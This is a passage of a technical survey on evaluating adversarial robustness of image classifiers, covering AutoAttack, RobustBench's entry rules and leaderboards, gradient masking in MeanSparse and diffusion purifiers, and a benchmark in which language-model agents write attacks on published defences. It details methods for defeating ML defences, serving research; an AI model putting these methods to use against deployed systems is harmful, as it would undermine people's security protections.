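They ran the network five times on each attack's images. For every test image, they kept the altered version that the network misclassified most often. They then reported the average accuracy over five runs.

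Nine results on CIFAR-10 came from three defences. The first is an ensemble of five randomised networks. The second, ME-Net, removes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. The third, JEM, is a classifier that also works as a generative model, and it can refine an image with a number of random steps before classifying it.

| Defence | Budget | Published accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
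|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 8/255 | 51.48% | 45.56% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 8/255 | 52.8% | 26.3% |
| ME-Net without it | 8/255 | 40.8% | 18.2% |
| JEM, 10 steps | 8/255 | 47.6% | 9.92% |
| JEM, 1 step | 8/255 | 41.8% | 8.15% |
| JEM, no steps | 8/255 | 19.8% | 6.36% |
| JEM, 10 steps | 4/255 | 72.6% | 47.97% |
| JEM, 1 step | 4/255 | 67.1% | 45.49% |
| JEM, no steps | 4/255 | 50.8% | 42.55% |

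All nine accuracy figures fell, seven of them by more than 10 points. APGD on cross-entropy was the strongest single attack in every case. Six of the nine results concern JEM, which narrows the evidence. Croce and Hein directly attacked only the JEM version without refinement steps, using the ordinary attacks without averaging, and reused the altered images on the versions with 1 and 10 steps. Attacking those versions directly might have lowered their accuracy further.

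The results on JEM support the decision to leave out FAB. At 8/255, FAB left accuracy between 62% and 67%, while APGD on cross-entropy left no more than 12%. According to Croce and Hein, the released code's setting for randomised defences also omits the Square Attack and runs only the two untargeted APGD attacks, averaging 20 gradients at each step. At 100 iterations per attack, this takes 4,000 backward passes per image, about twice as many as the standard version.

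### A minimum, by its authors' account

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, without claiming it was the ultimate attack. They recommended it because it had worked reasonably well on every network they tried, with moderate computation and no tuning.

AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the k-winners-take-all defence to 18.50%, which refuted the published 52.4% but still overestimated the defence's robustness. When Croce and Hein gave the Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. Tramèr and his co-authors had already reduced it to 0.16% with an attack designed specifically for this defence.

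## AutoAttack as the common standard: RobustBench, 2020 to 2026

After retesting 49 networks, Croce and Hein kept a public list of AutoAttack results. Later in 2020, they and several colleagues expanded it into RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests every network with the same attack. To enter, a team must have a public paper about its method and share the trained network. The maintainers then run AutoAttack on it. They also accept a team's own figures, but mark these as unverified and may remove them if the team never shares the network. In *VanillaBench*, a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust networks lose, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 robust networks in RobustBench's tables for CIFAR-10 (one table for L-infinity and one for L2), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

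### Three conditions for entry

RobustBench excludes defences that tend to make standard attacks fail without making the network more robust.

RobustBench requires that a network's gradients with respect to the input be generally non-zero. This rules out defences that round the pixel values, for example. An evaluator could attack these without gradients, but such attacks are usually weaker. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is another option, but it is hard to standardise because the evaluator must choose a smooth substitute function for each defence. Croce and colleagues knew of no competitive defence that relied on zero gradients alone, so they expected the rule to exclude little of value.

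The network must also give the same output every time it processes the same image. Averaging gradients over random draws often, but not always, defeats a randomised defence. The noise weakens both white-box and black-box attacks. It also changes what robust accuracy means, because the network can classify the same attacked image correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next.

Finally, the network must not run an optimisation loop while it classifies an image. Defense-GAN breaks this rule because it searches for the nearest image that its generator can produce. Backpropagating through such a search is difficult or takes a great deal of computation, so evaluators usually have to combine hand-written losses instead.

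These rules also keep out some defences that work. RobustBench exempts methods with provable guarantees from its general criticism, and some of these methods depend on randomness. Croce and colleagues valued reliable results more than admitting every defence, so they accepted that their conditions might bias the leaderboard. They promised to lift a condition once there was a reliable standard test for the defences it excludes.

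### Two accuracy columns and a flag

Each row of a RobustBench table gives a network's accuracy under AutoAttack and, in a separate column, its lowest accuracy under any known attack. RobustBench calls the second figure the "best known robust accuracy" and ranks networks by it, because the lowest upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy is the closest to it.

In the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the accuracy under AutoAttack equals the best known robust accuracy for 82 of 98 robust networks. For 11 more, the designers combined AutoAttack with another attack, MultiTargeted, which lowered the accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points. Further attacks lowered the accuracy of the remaining five by between 0.37 and 11.1 points.

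The largest loss was on the k-winners-take-all network, where the Square Attack had cut accuracy by more than ten points beyond the gradient-based attacks, to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues recognised this as one of the warning signs from the 2019 checklist. They ran the Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. (The 0.16% that Tramèr and his co-authors reached was on a different network with the same defence.)

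Because of this case, AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever the Square Attack lowers accuracy over 0.2 points further than the gradient-based attacks do, and RobustBench flags the network's result as potentially unreliable. The maintainers then try further attacks and invite others to do the same.

### Scores since 2020

The table below compares the best network from 2020 with the current leader, using best known accuracy. The ImageNet scores are from the list Croce and colleagues publish with the RobustBench software, and the CIFAR-100 scores are from RobustBench.

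| Dataset | L-infinity budget | Best network from 2020 | Current leader | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 65.87% | 73.71% | 7.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 36.88% | 42.66% | 5.78 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 38.14% | 59.68% | 21.54 |

The RobustBench leaderboard may be out of date. When Bunzel used it in July 2026, its newest network dated from 2024. As of August 2025, the most recent change to RobustBench's code was on 31 March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

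The tables also omit some strong results. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet for a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images, over 11 points above the top entry in the ImageNet table.

Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 came with more training data. The leader, an adversarially trained network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), used 300 million synthetic images. RobustBench doesn't count synthetic images as extra data, although CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The best 2020 network used extra data by RobustBench's definition. The best network from that year without extra data kept 57.14% accuracy under AutoAttack.

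On ImageNet the top two networks are only 0.12 points apart. With 5,000 test images, that is a difference of six images.

### MeanSparse and the choice of column

The second-placed network on CIFAR-10 has a higher AutoAttack accuracy than the leader. It uses MeanSparse, a small addition to a network that has already gone through adversarial training. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, start from the idea that small variations around a feature's average value carry little information about the image but give an attacker something to exploit. They block these variations as follows:

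1. Freeze the network's weights, run the training images through it, and record the mean and standard deviation of each channel of features.
2. Before each activation function, replace any feature value within α standard deviations of its channel's mean with the mean itself. Leave all other values unchanged.
3. Try several values of α and keep the one that gives the highest measured robustness without noticeably lowering ordinary accuracy.

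If a channel has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, and α is 0.25, every value from −0.05 to 0.45 becomes 0.2. An attacker who starts with a feature value of 0.3 has to move it outside that range to change the output. Until then, the gradient through that feature is exactly zero. This is like the rounding defence, but it happens inside the network and affects only some of the features. The network as a whole still has non-zero gradients, so it meets RobustBench's condition.

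The operator doesn't remove the adversarial examples beyond the edge of the band. It may even make some easier to reach, since moving the feature from 0.3 to just over 0.45 shifts the output by more than 0.25.

Adding MeanSparse to the leading CIFAR-10 network raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, which would have been a record. But APGD with BPDA, which supplies a usable gradient inside the blocked band, reduced accuracy to 73.10%, 0.61 points below the original network's accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack had therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 218 of the 10,000 test images.

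The same reversal happened in all four tables:

| Table | Original network, best known | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

Comparing the two best known figures is reasonably fair, even though the MeanSparse networks faced an additional attack, APGD with BPDA. The original networks have no MeanSparse operator for BPDA to replace, so for them this attack is the same as ordinary APGD, which AutoAttack already includes. All of these figures are still upper bounds. Differences of about half a point remove the evidence that MeanSparse makes a network more robust, but they don't prove that it makes one less robust.

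Amini and colleagues knew that their MeanSparse operator masked gradients, and they ran two tests to see whether this explained the improvement. Both used a smaller CIFAR-10 network and several values of α, including 0.20 and 0.35. The first test used the Square Attack, which needs no gradients, and accuracy rose from 57.37% without MeanSparse to 60.30% with α at 0.20. But APGD reduced accuracy on the same network to 50.37%, so the Square Attack was missing adversarial examples for about a tenth of the images and was too weak to confirm a gain of one or two points.

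The other test used an adaptive version of PGD that penalized changes to the blocked features, so that the attack would work through the remaining ones. With α at 0.35, it lowered accuracy only from 55.50% to 55.26%, well above the original network's 51.56%. This attack avoided the blocked features, whereas BPDA restores their gradients.

RobustBench didn't flag the MeanSparse result, probably because the flag depends on the Square Attack finding errors that the gradient-based attacks missed. The gradients were only partly masked, so APGD was weaker than it should have been but still much stronger than the Square Attack.

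Which network ranks first therefore depends on whether the ranking uses AutoAttack accuracy or best known accuracy. Bunzel measured robustness only by AutoAttack accuracy and named a MeanSparse network the most robust in all four tables, although no MeanSparse network leads any of them by best known accuracy.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The main finding of *VanillaBench* doesn't depend on that choice, because it concerns accuracy on unaltered images, which MeanSparse hardly changes. Papers on robustness usually report this accuracy for the robust network but not for an ordinary one. Bunzel collected accuracies for ordinary networks from public leaderboards, software libraries and the original papers, and subtracted them from the robust networks' accuracies. The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points.

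| RobustBench table | Robust networks | Behind the best ordinary network | Behind an ordinary network of the same design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 98 | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 20 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 38 | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column gives the better estimate of how much accuracy is lost through adversarial training, because it compares networks of the same design, while the best ordinary networks often have stronger designs. It covers all 30 networks on ImageNet but only 41, 9 and 10 in the other three tables, because for the rest nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design. These comparisons aren't controlled experiments, since the ordinary and robust networks came from different groups with different training recipes. Some of the robust networks also had additional training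 images, which probably makes the loss look smaller than it is.

The shortfall is smaller for recent networks. The CIFAR-10 leader classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, about six points less than the best ordinary network's 99.50%. On ImageNet, robust networks published in 2019 had an average accuracy of 62.56% on unaltered images, and those from 2024 averaged 77.35%. The best ordinary network reached 91.0%.

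### The case for a fixed test

Before RobustBench, the RobustML project collected claims about defences and relied on outside researchers to check them. Croce and colleagues considered the project valuable, but researchers checked claims too rarely for it to give an up-to-date picture of the field. Another benchmark, DEEPSEC, tested many attacks but reported their average, which is a poor measure of worst-case robustness. RobustBench's maintainers run a fixed test on every entry, which avoids both problems and makes comparisons like Bunzel's possible.

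A standard attack also prevents designers from choosing a weak one, deliberately or by accident. Most designers of the 13 defences that Tramèr and his co-authors broke had chosen their own attack settings.

AutoAttack takes little working time as well as little computation. An adaptive attack requires someone to study the defence and write new code, whereas the RobustBench software runs a standard evaluation with a single function call. RobustBench argues that, for networks that meet its conditions, AutoAttack can mostly estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks.

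A small network in the CIFAR-10 table, trained for certification, keeps 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, and at least 32.24% of its predictions have been proved robust. AutoAttack therefore overestimates this network's robust accuracy by at most 0.40 percentage points. For the large networks at the top of the table, the only evidence that AutoAttack's estimates are accurate is that further attacks have rarely lowered them by much.

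Croce and colleagues said they would replace AutoAttack if another attack without settings to tune did consistently better on many networks using a similar amount of compute. The faster and slightly stronger attack from Liu and colleagues seems a plausible candidate, but RobustBench still uses AutoAttack. Switching would make new scores harder to compare with old ones, and the gain in accuracy may be very small.

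### When defences adapt to the test

Anyone designing a defence knows in advance which attacks AutoAttack will run. Croce and colleagues worried that new defences would become overadapted to it, which can happen without any intent to cheat. If a team tries 20 versions of a network and keeps the one with the highest AutoAttack accuracy, it may be selecting for real robustness or for a quirk that makes APGD fail.

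MeanSparse selects α by accuracy under APGD. A wider band can raise this accuracy either by blocking more of the attacker's changes or by hiding more of the gradient. Selecting α by accuracy under APGD with BPDA would have removed much of this ambiguity.

Attacks can also overfit to a fixed set of networks. Researchers had tested new attacks on the same two defences so often, one of them from Mądry and colleagues, that the best two results on that group's CIFAR-10 network differed by only 0.03 points. Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks had overfitted to these defences. They made more than 80 networks available for download partly so that researchers could test attacks on a wider range.

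RobustBench's main protection against overadaptation is its column for best known accuracy, which depends on people continuing to attack networks that have already passed AutoAttack. RobustML had too few volunteers doing this. When the best known accuracy matches the AutoAttack accuracy, several stronger attacks may have failed or nobody may have tried one, and the table doesn't show which.

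## Where AutoAttack overestimates robustness, 2021 to 2026

RobustBench doesn't accept defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop on each image, but the designers of these defences often report AutoAttack results anyway. Better attacks have since lowered several of these results by 20 to 50 percentage points. AutoAttack overestimated robustness in some cases because it used the wrong gradients, and in others because of flaws in its own design.

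### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean images before classifying them. Their defence, DiffPure, has three stages:

1. Mix the image with random noise: x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise, where α is between 0 and 1.
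2. Run the diffusion model's denoising steps on x_noisy.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. Enough noise hides the attacker's changes, but too much also hides the image's content. Their defense, DiffPure, kept 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack on 512 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best comparable network adversarially trained without extra data.

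An attacker has to backpropagate through every denoising step, which takes more memory as the number of steps grows. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and needs only a fixed amount of memory. This gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on that of a numerical solver. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) instead computed gradients through a shortened purifier, with few enough steps for ordinary backpropagation, and then tested the altered images on the full defence.

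| Attack on DiffPure | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) | 81.45% |
| PGD, adjoint gradients | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack, gradients from the shortened purifier | 63.60% |
| PGD, gradients from the shortened purifier | 46.84% |

PGD here averaged its gradients over 20 random draws. Changing the gradient lowered accuracy by 27.5 points, and replacing AutoAttack with PGD lowered it by 16.8 points. The 16.8-point drop may occur because AutoAttack can stop attacking an image after a single misclassification. A random defence may make that error by chance and classify the image correctly after the next purification.

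BPDA does badly because it treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this is nearly true of blurring and JPEG compression, but diffusion purifiers alter even unattacked images substantially.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, computed DiffPure's exact gradient by storing only the intermediate images and recalculating each step during backpropagation. They found mistakes in every earlier implementation of this method. In one, rounding in a popular software library made the forward and backward passes use slightly different time steps. With these mistakes fixed, ten steps of AutoAttack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 48.05%, compared with 62.11% under an earlier attack. AutoAttack can therefore be effective against DiffPure when the gradients are computed correctly.

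Both of those figures come from purifying each final image once. If an attacked image fools the classifier in 20% of purifications, the verdict depends heavily on the scoring rule:

| Scoring rule | Chance that the image counts as robust |
|---|---|
| One purification | 80% |
| All of ten purifications must be right | 0.8^10, or about 11% |
| More than half of ten must be right | about 97% |

The strict rule suits a system that lets an attacker resubmit the same image, such as a login check that allows ten attempts. Majority voting is effectively a different defence and takes ten times as much computation. With a larger classifier than the one above, Kassis and colleagues measured 17.19% robust accuracy under the strict rule and 39.45% under majority voting. On unaltered images, accuracy was 89.06% under the strict rule and 91.02% under majority voting, so randomness alone accounts for only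 a small part of the gap between the two rules under attack.

Kassis and colleagues also proved that an attack with accurate gradients can steer the diffusion model into generating an image that the classifier gets wrong, so it doesn't have to evade the purifier. They argue that this makes specialised attacks unnecessary. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had argued that averaging gradients over all purifications weakens an attack, so their specialised attack concentrated on the purifications that were easiest to exploit. When Kassis and colleagues ran both approaches with their corrected gradients and majority voting, the specialised attack succeeded on three more images out of 256 on DiffPure. On a second purifier, GDMP, it was weaker, leaving 25.39% accuracy, compared with 16.8% for the non-specialised attack.

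The most extreme case is MimicDiffusion, which generates its purified image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. The gradient through the guidance needs second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default, so the original attack had almost no gradient to follow. With those derivatives included, AutoAttack cut accuracy to 25.78% under majority voting.

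Some newer work uses stricter tests. *NADD* (2026), for example, follows Lee and Kim's protocol. But *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports 76.63% for a new randomised network under the randomised version of AutoAttack. It compares this with DiffPure's original 71.29% (for the larger classifier), even though other teams had lowered that figure years earlier. The paper does also use black-box and transfer attacks to check for gradient masking.

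### Defences that optimise at prediction time

Other defences adjust the image, or the network's internal values, by running an optimisation for each prediction. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine of these and measured lower accuracy than reported for all nine. Here are five of them, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Defence | Reported | Re-measured | Same network without the defence | Slowdown |
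|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer that settles into a stable state | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Purification by label consistency | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Purification guided by a detector | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Score-based purification | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Four of the nine defences, including two in this table, made an already robust network weaker.

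The first row shows a flaw in how people use AutoAttack. The defence's designers ran it partly on the network without the extra layer, then transferred the resulting images to the full defence. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool the network or when the network already misclassifies that image. Because the underlying network was fairly robust, most of the transferred images were unaltered. Croce and colleagues instead ran APGD on every image and kept the version with the highest loss, even if it hadn't fooled the first network, since such an image may still cross the decision boundary of the full defence. Accuracy under transfer fell from 60.9% to 52.2%.

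The anti-adversary defence slightly changes each image to make the network more confident in its existing prediction. This almost never changes the prediction, so it can't make the network more robust. But it makes the scores so extreme that they no longer guide PGD or the Square Attack. Croce and colleagues tested the network with RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, and accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defence. Adversarial images computed on the undefended network reduced accuracy to 63.7% in both cases.

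Label-consistency purification changes an image until the network gives similar outputs for two distorted copies of it. It tries eleven budgets with five steps each, which makes it slow. Its designers found that a one-step attack often beat PGD, which is one of the warning signs from 2019. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients at the intermediate and final images to push the whole sequence towards an error. This attack reduced accuracy to 3.7%.

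For score-based purification, Lee and Kim measured robust accuracy of 59.53% with AutoAttack and 33.48% with PGD. The PGD result is very close to the 33.7% that Croce and colleagues had obtained separately, using APGD with 200 random draws per step.

### A multi-resolution ensemble

*Ensemble everything everywhere* describes a defence that needs no adversarial training. It stacks noisy copies of the image at several resolutions (32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide for CIFAR-10), takes predictions from intermediate layers of the network, and combines them using a rule called CrossMax. The paper reports about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, close to the best adversarially trained networks. Attacks on the defence also produced images that people could recognise as the target class, which many researchers regard as a sign of real robustness.

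CrossMax works on a table with one row of logits per layer. It subtracts the highest value in each row, then the highest value in each column, and finally takes the k-th highest value in each column as that class's score. Suppose three layers give these logits, and k is 2:

| Layer | Cat | Dog | Cat after subtraction | Dog after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
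| 3 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

The second-highest values are 0 for cat and −1 for dog, so the prediction is "cat". If an attacker raises the first layer's dog logit from 2 to 3.5, the dog score stays at −1. The attacker has made progress, but the gradient through that layer is zero. If the dog score were a plain average of the dog logits, it would have risen by 0.5.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) therefore attacked a copy of the network altered to use the average, then tried the resulting adversarial images on the real network. They trained the defence with its published code and tested 100 images per dataset. Each row below adds something to the attack in the row above, except the last, which counts an image as broken if either of two attacks broke it.

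| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the averaging copy, then transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more draws and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a similar APGD attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

No step in this sequence was new. The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax, a change specific to this defence that a fixed ensemble of attacks would not include.

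The first version of this reply also had a serious error. Its attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the 8/255 budget from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so changes could grow to 160/255. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the mistake. It was then acknowledged, and the claim of near-zero accuracy was withdrawn.

Successful attacks are easy to verify, and Zhang and colleagues now recommend doing so by saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program that uses no information about the attack. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence. That is higher than Zhang and colleagues' 13.6%, but still less than half of AutoAttack's estimate.

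### Testing the attack instead of the defence

In all these cases, nobody knew the first attack had failed until someone built a better one. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann et al., 2022) proposes a test that avoids this problem by planting adversarial examples and checking whether the attack finds them. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the evaluator keeps the defended network but replaces its last layer, training the new layer so that every test image has a neighbour within the perturbation budget that the network assigns to a different class. If an attack misses these planted examples, it is too weak to trust.

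Take the two-value input from earlier, starting at (0.5, 0.5) with ε = 0.10, and plant an error at (0.6, 0.4) by using the margin

m = 0.15 − (a − b)

The margin is 0.15 at the start and −0.05 at the planted point. An attack that changes only b can't reduce the margin below 0.05, so it fails the test regardless of its results on the real classifier. The evaluator also has to set the threshold so that random guessing doesn't succeed too easily.

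The original evaluation of *Ensemble everything everywhere* found the planted adversarial example for only 60% of images. That result would have been enough to reject the paper's robustness figures before anyone wrote a stronger attack. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because planted examples may be easier to find than natural ones.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six checks that a program can run on the record of an attack. One detects missing or zero gradients. Another detects a "silent success", where the search passes through an adversarial example but returns a later point that the network classifies correctly. The alternating PGD run with a step of 0.04, from the section on PGD, would trigger this check. Each check has a corresponding fix, such as returning the best point instead of the last.

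Checking convergence is simpler still, since it only requires running the attack for longer. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on images of web pages and continues its attack to 180 iterations, with an extra APGD restart. One purifier's accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Another's fell by 15.0, so the shorter attack had clearly not converged against it, although with only 20 pages the drop could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 30 points.

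Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, builds such checks into a software package released in April 2026. One of them is the first-order stationarity condition. For an L-infinity budget, with g the gradient and δ the current change, it is usually written as

ε · (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) − (g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ)

The first part is the largest rise in the loss that a linear approximation allows, and the second is how much of that rise the attack has already achieved. A large value after a long attack suggests that the gradient keeps changing direction and the search hasn't converged. But the value is also zero when the gradient is zero, so this check can't detect gradient masking that stops PGD from moving at all.

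Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations flagged by the package had masked gradients. This figure doesn't measure how many masked networks the package missed. A second screening measure, based on how well the network separates classes internally, is about 30 times faster than an attack and ranks networks much as AutoAttack does. It is useful for quick comparisons, but it is judged by its agreement with AutoAttack, even where AutoAttack is wrong.

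### Faster and stronger ensembles

Attempts to replace AutoAttack have mostly made evaluation faster. *Less Is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) switched on the attacks in AutoAttack one at a time for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the percentage of images misclassified at a perturbation size of 8/255, with the running time in brackets as a percentage of the full ensemble's.

| Attacks used | Adversarially trained WideResNet | Adversarially trained transformer | k-winners-take-all |
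|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% (3%) | 40.3% (4%) | 64.3% (3%) |
| Plus targeted APGD | 32.2% (23%) | 41.8% (23%) | 75.6% (29%) |
| Plus FAB | 32.2% (51%) | 41.9% (51%) | 75.6% (53%) |
| Plus Square Attack | 32.2% (100%) | 41.9% (100%) | 86.5% (100%) |

For adversarially trained networks, the last two attacks take over three quarters of the time and find at most one more image in a thousand. The k-winners-take-all network masks its gradients, and there the Square Attack adds almost 11 points. The paper recommends using only the two APGD attacks unless an evaluator suspects masking. The difficulty is knowing when to suspect it, because the Square Attack is also AutoAttack's main alarm. (MeanSparse showed that even this alarm can stay silent.)

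The Adaptive Auto Attack of Liu and colleagues, described earlier, also mainly saves time. MALT, from *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024), changes which wrong classes the attack aims at. AutoAttack picks the nine with the highest logits. MALT divides each class's logit gap by how fast the gap can shrink, which estimates the distance to that class:

(logit of y − logit of t) / ‖gradient of that difference‖

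MALT ranks target classes by distance, which is the score gap divided by the rate at which it shrinks. If a class trails by 2 and the gap shrinks at a rate of 1, its distance is 2. A class that trails by 3 with a gap shrinking at a rate of 3 has a distance of 1, so it is the better target despite its lower score. This ranking can't help on CIFAR-10, where AutoAttack already tries all nine wrong classes. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Melamed and colleagues report that MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, as well as some others, and ran five times faster.

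Larger gains come from attacks that correct a specific weakness in the gradient. Talluri cites the Margin Decomposition attack, which beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. It targets networks where one part of the margin has a much larger gradient than the other, so ordinary attacks follow mainly the larger gradient.

### Whether the perturbations are realistic

All these criticisms accept AutoAttack's threat model, but Lorenz, Strassel and colleagues rejected it in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021). They found that simple detectors, and even people, could spot AutoAttack's changes to CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 nearly every time, while other attacks with similar success rates were much harder to detect. Detection was even easier at higher resolutions. They concluded that a RobustBench score is a poor indicator of practical security.

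The detection results are less damaging than they look, because AutoAttack doesn't try to avoid detectors. Carlini and Wagner's attacks on ten detectors showed that results can change greatly when an attacker includes the detector in the loss. A worst-case test also has a different purpose from a simulation of real attacks, since it counts an error even if no criminal would cause it that way. Carlini and colleagues' argument for small budgets implies that a low RobustBench score is evidence of poor security, but that a high score doesn't guarantee good security. Lorenz and colleagues' criticism is therefore right about anyone who treats a high score as a guarantee.

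Fort raises the opposite possibility, that a perturbation of 8/255 sometimes changes what people see. Most of a lecture audience chose "road" from a short list of classes when shown an attacked picture of a house, as the network had. The same happened with an attacked picture of the sea, which they labeled "mountain". If this were common, AutoAttack would underestimate robustness by counting reasonable answers as errors. But two images and a restricted list of answers are weak evidence that it is common.

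Other researchers think the usual budgets are too narrow. Kassis and colleagues replaced the limit on pixel changes with a limit on perceived difference, and spread smooth changes over neighbouring pixels. This left DiffPure with about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 even under majority voting, and adding an adversarially trained classifier didn't help. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for a version of DiffPure under the same attack, though its own newer purifier holds up better. The altered images lie outside the 8/255 budget, so these results don't correct the figures for that budget, but they do show that those figures are a poor guide to robustness against other kinds of change. Even among leading networks, Talluri found a gap of 23.5 points between average accuracy across several threat models and accuracy under the worst of them.

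### Automating the adaptive attack

Most of the corrections in this section required an expert to read the defence's code and write an attack for it. Talluri's package automates part of this work by choosing from more than 50 known attacks and escalating according to what has worked before. Writing an attack for an unfamiliar defence is harder to automate, and researchers have begun to use language models for this.

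Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, collected 51 working implementations of published defences, along with 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. A language-model agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its original value. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the team built an agent that works through four tasks in order. This is how far the best model on real code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got with the 51 published defences:

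| Task | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get scores | 31 |
| Make the calculation differentiable | 22 |
| Find a useful direction with one gradient step | 13 |
| Extend this to a working iterative attack | 11 |

More attempts failed at the first stage than at any later one, before robustness could be tested. Research code is often old and poorly documented, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 18 of the 24 tidy versions, but did much worse than its successor on real code. At later stages, the agents repeated mistakes that people had made. One replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented gradient that was just the sum of the pixels. When a defence masked its gradients and PGD stalled, the model never managed to repair them.

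An attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, far less than an expert's time. These results come from early 2025 models and are a poor guide to current agents, although Talluri still used them as the reference point in April 2026. Twenty of the 51 attempts ended because the model couldn't get unfamiliar code to run, and coding agents have since become much better at that.

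## Attacking edges with projected gradient descent, 2018 to 2021

A graph consists of nodes, such as people or scientific papers, and edges that link pairs of them, such as friendships or citations. An edge either exists or doesn't, so an attacker can't change one by a small amount. Early attacks on graph models therefore chose edges one at a time. In 2019 one team adapted projected gradient descent (PGD) to graphs by letting edges take fractional values during the search. In 2021 another team extended the method to graphs with millions of nodes and found that attacks using the usual surrogate losses had wasted many of their allowed edge changes.

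### Graphs and graph convolutional networks

The adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per node, and the entry for nodes i and j is 1 if an edge links them and 0 if not. A second matrix, X, holds the nodes' features, such as which words occur in each paper.

In node classification, a model receives the whole graph and the labels of a few nodes, and predicts the labels of the rest. Cora-ML, a common test graph, has 2,810 papers in seven classes, with 7,981 citation links between them.

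The usual model for this task is the graph convolutional network (GCN), a graph neural network whose layers each compute

H_next = ReLU( Â · H · W )

H holds one row of numbers per node and starts as X. W holds the learned weights, and Â is a rescaled adjacency matrix. Each node's new row is a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours, where the weight between nodes i and j is 1/√(dᵢ·dⱼ) and dᵢ is node i's number of edges plus one. The last layer returns class probabilities instead of applying ReLU.

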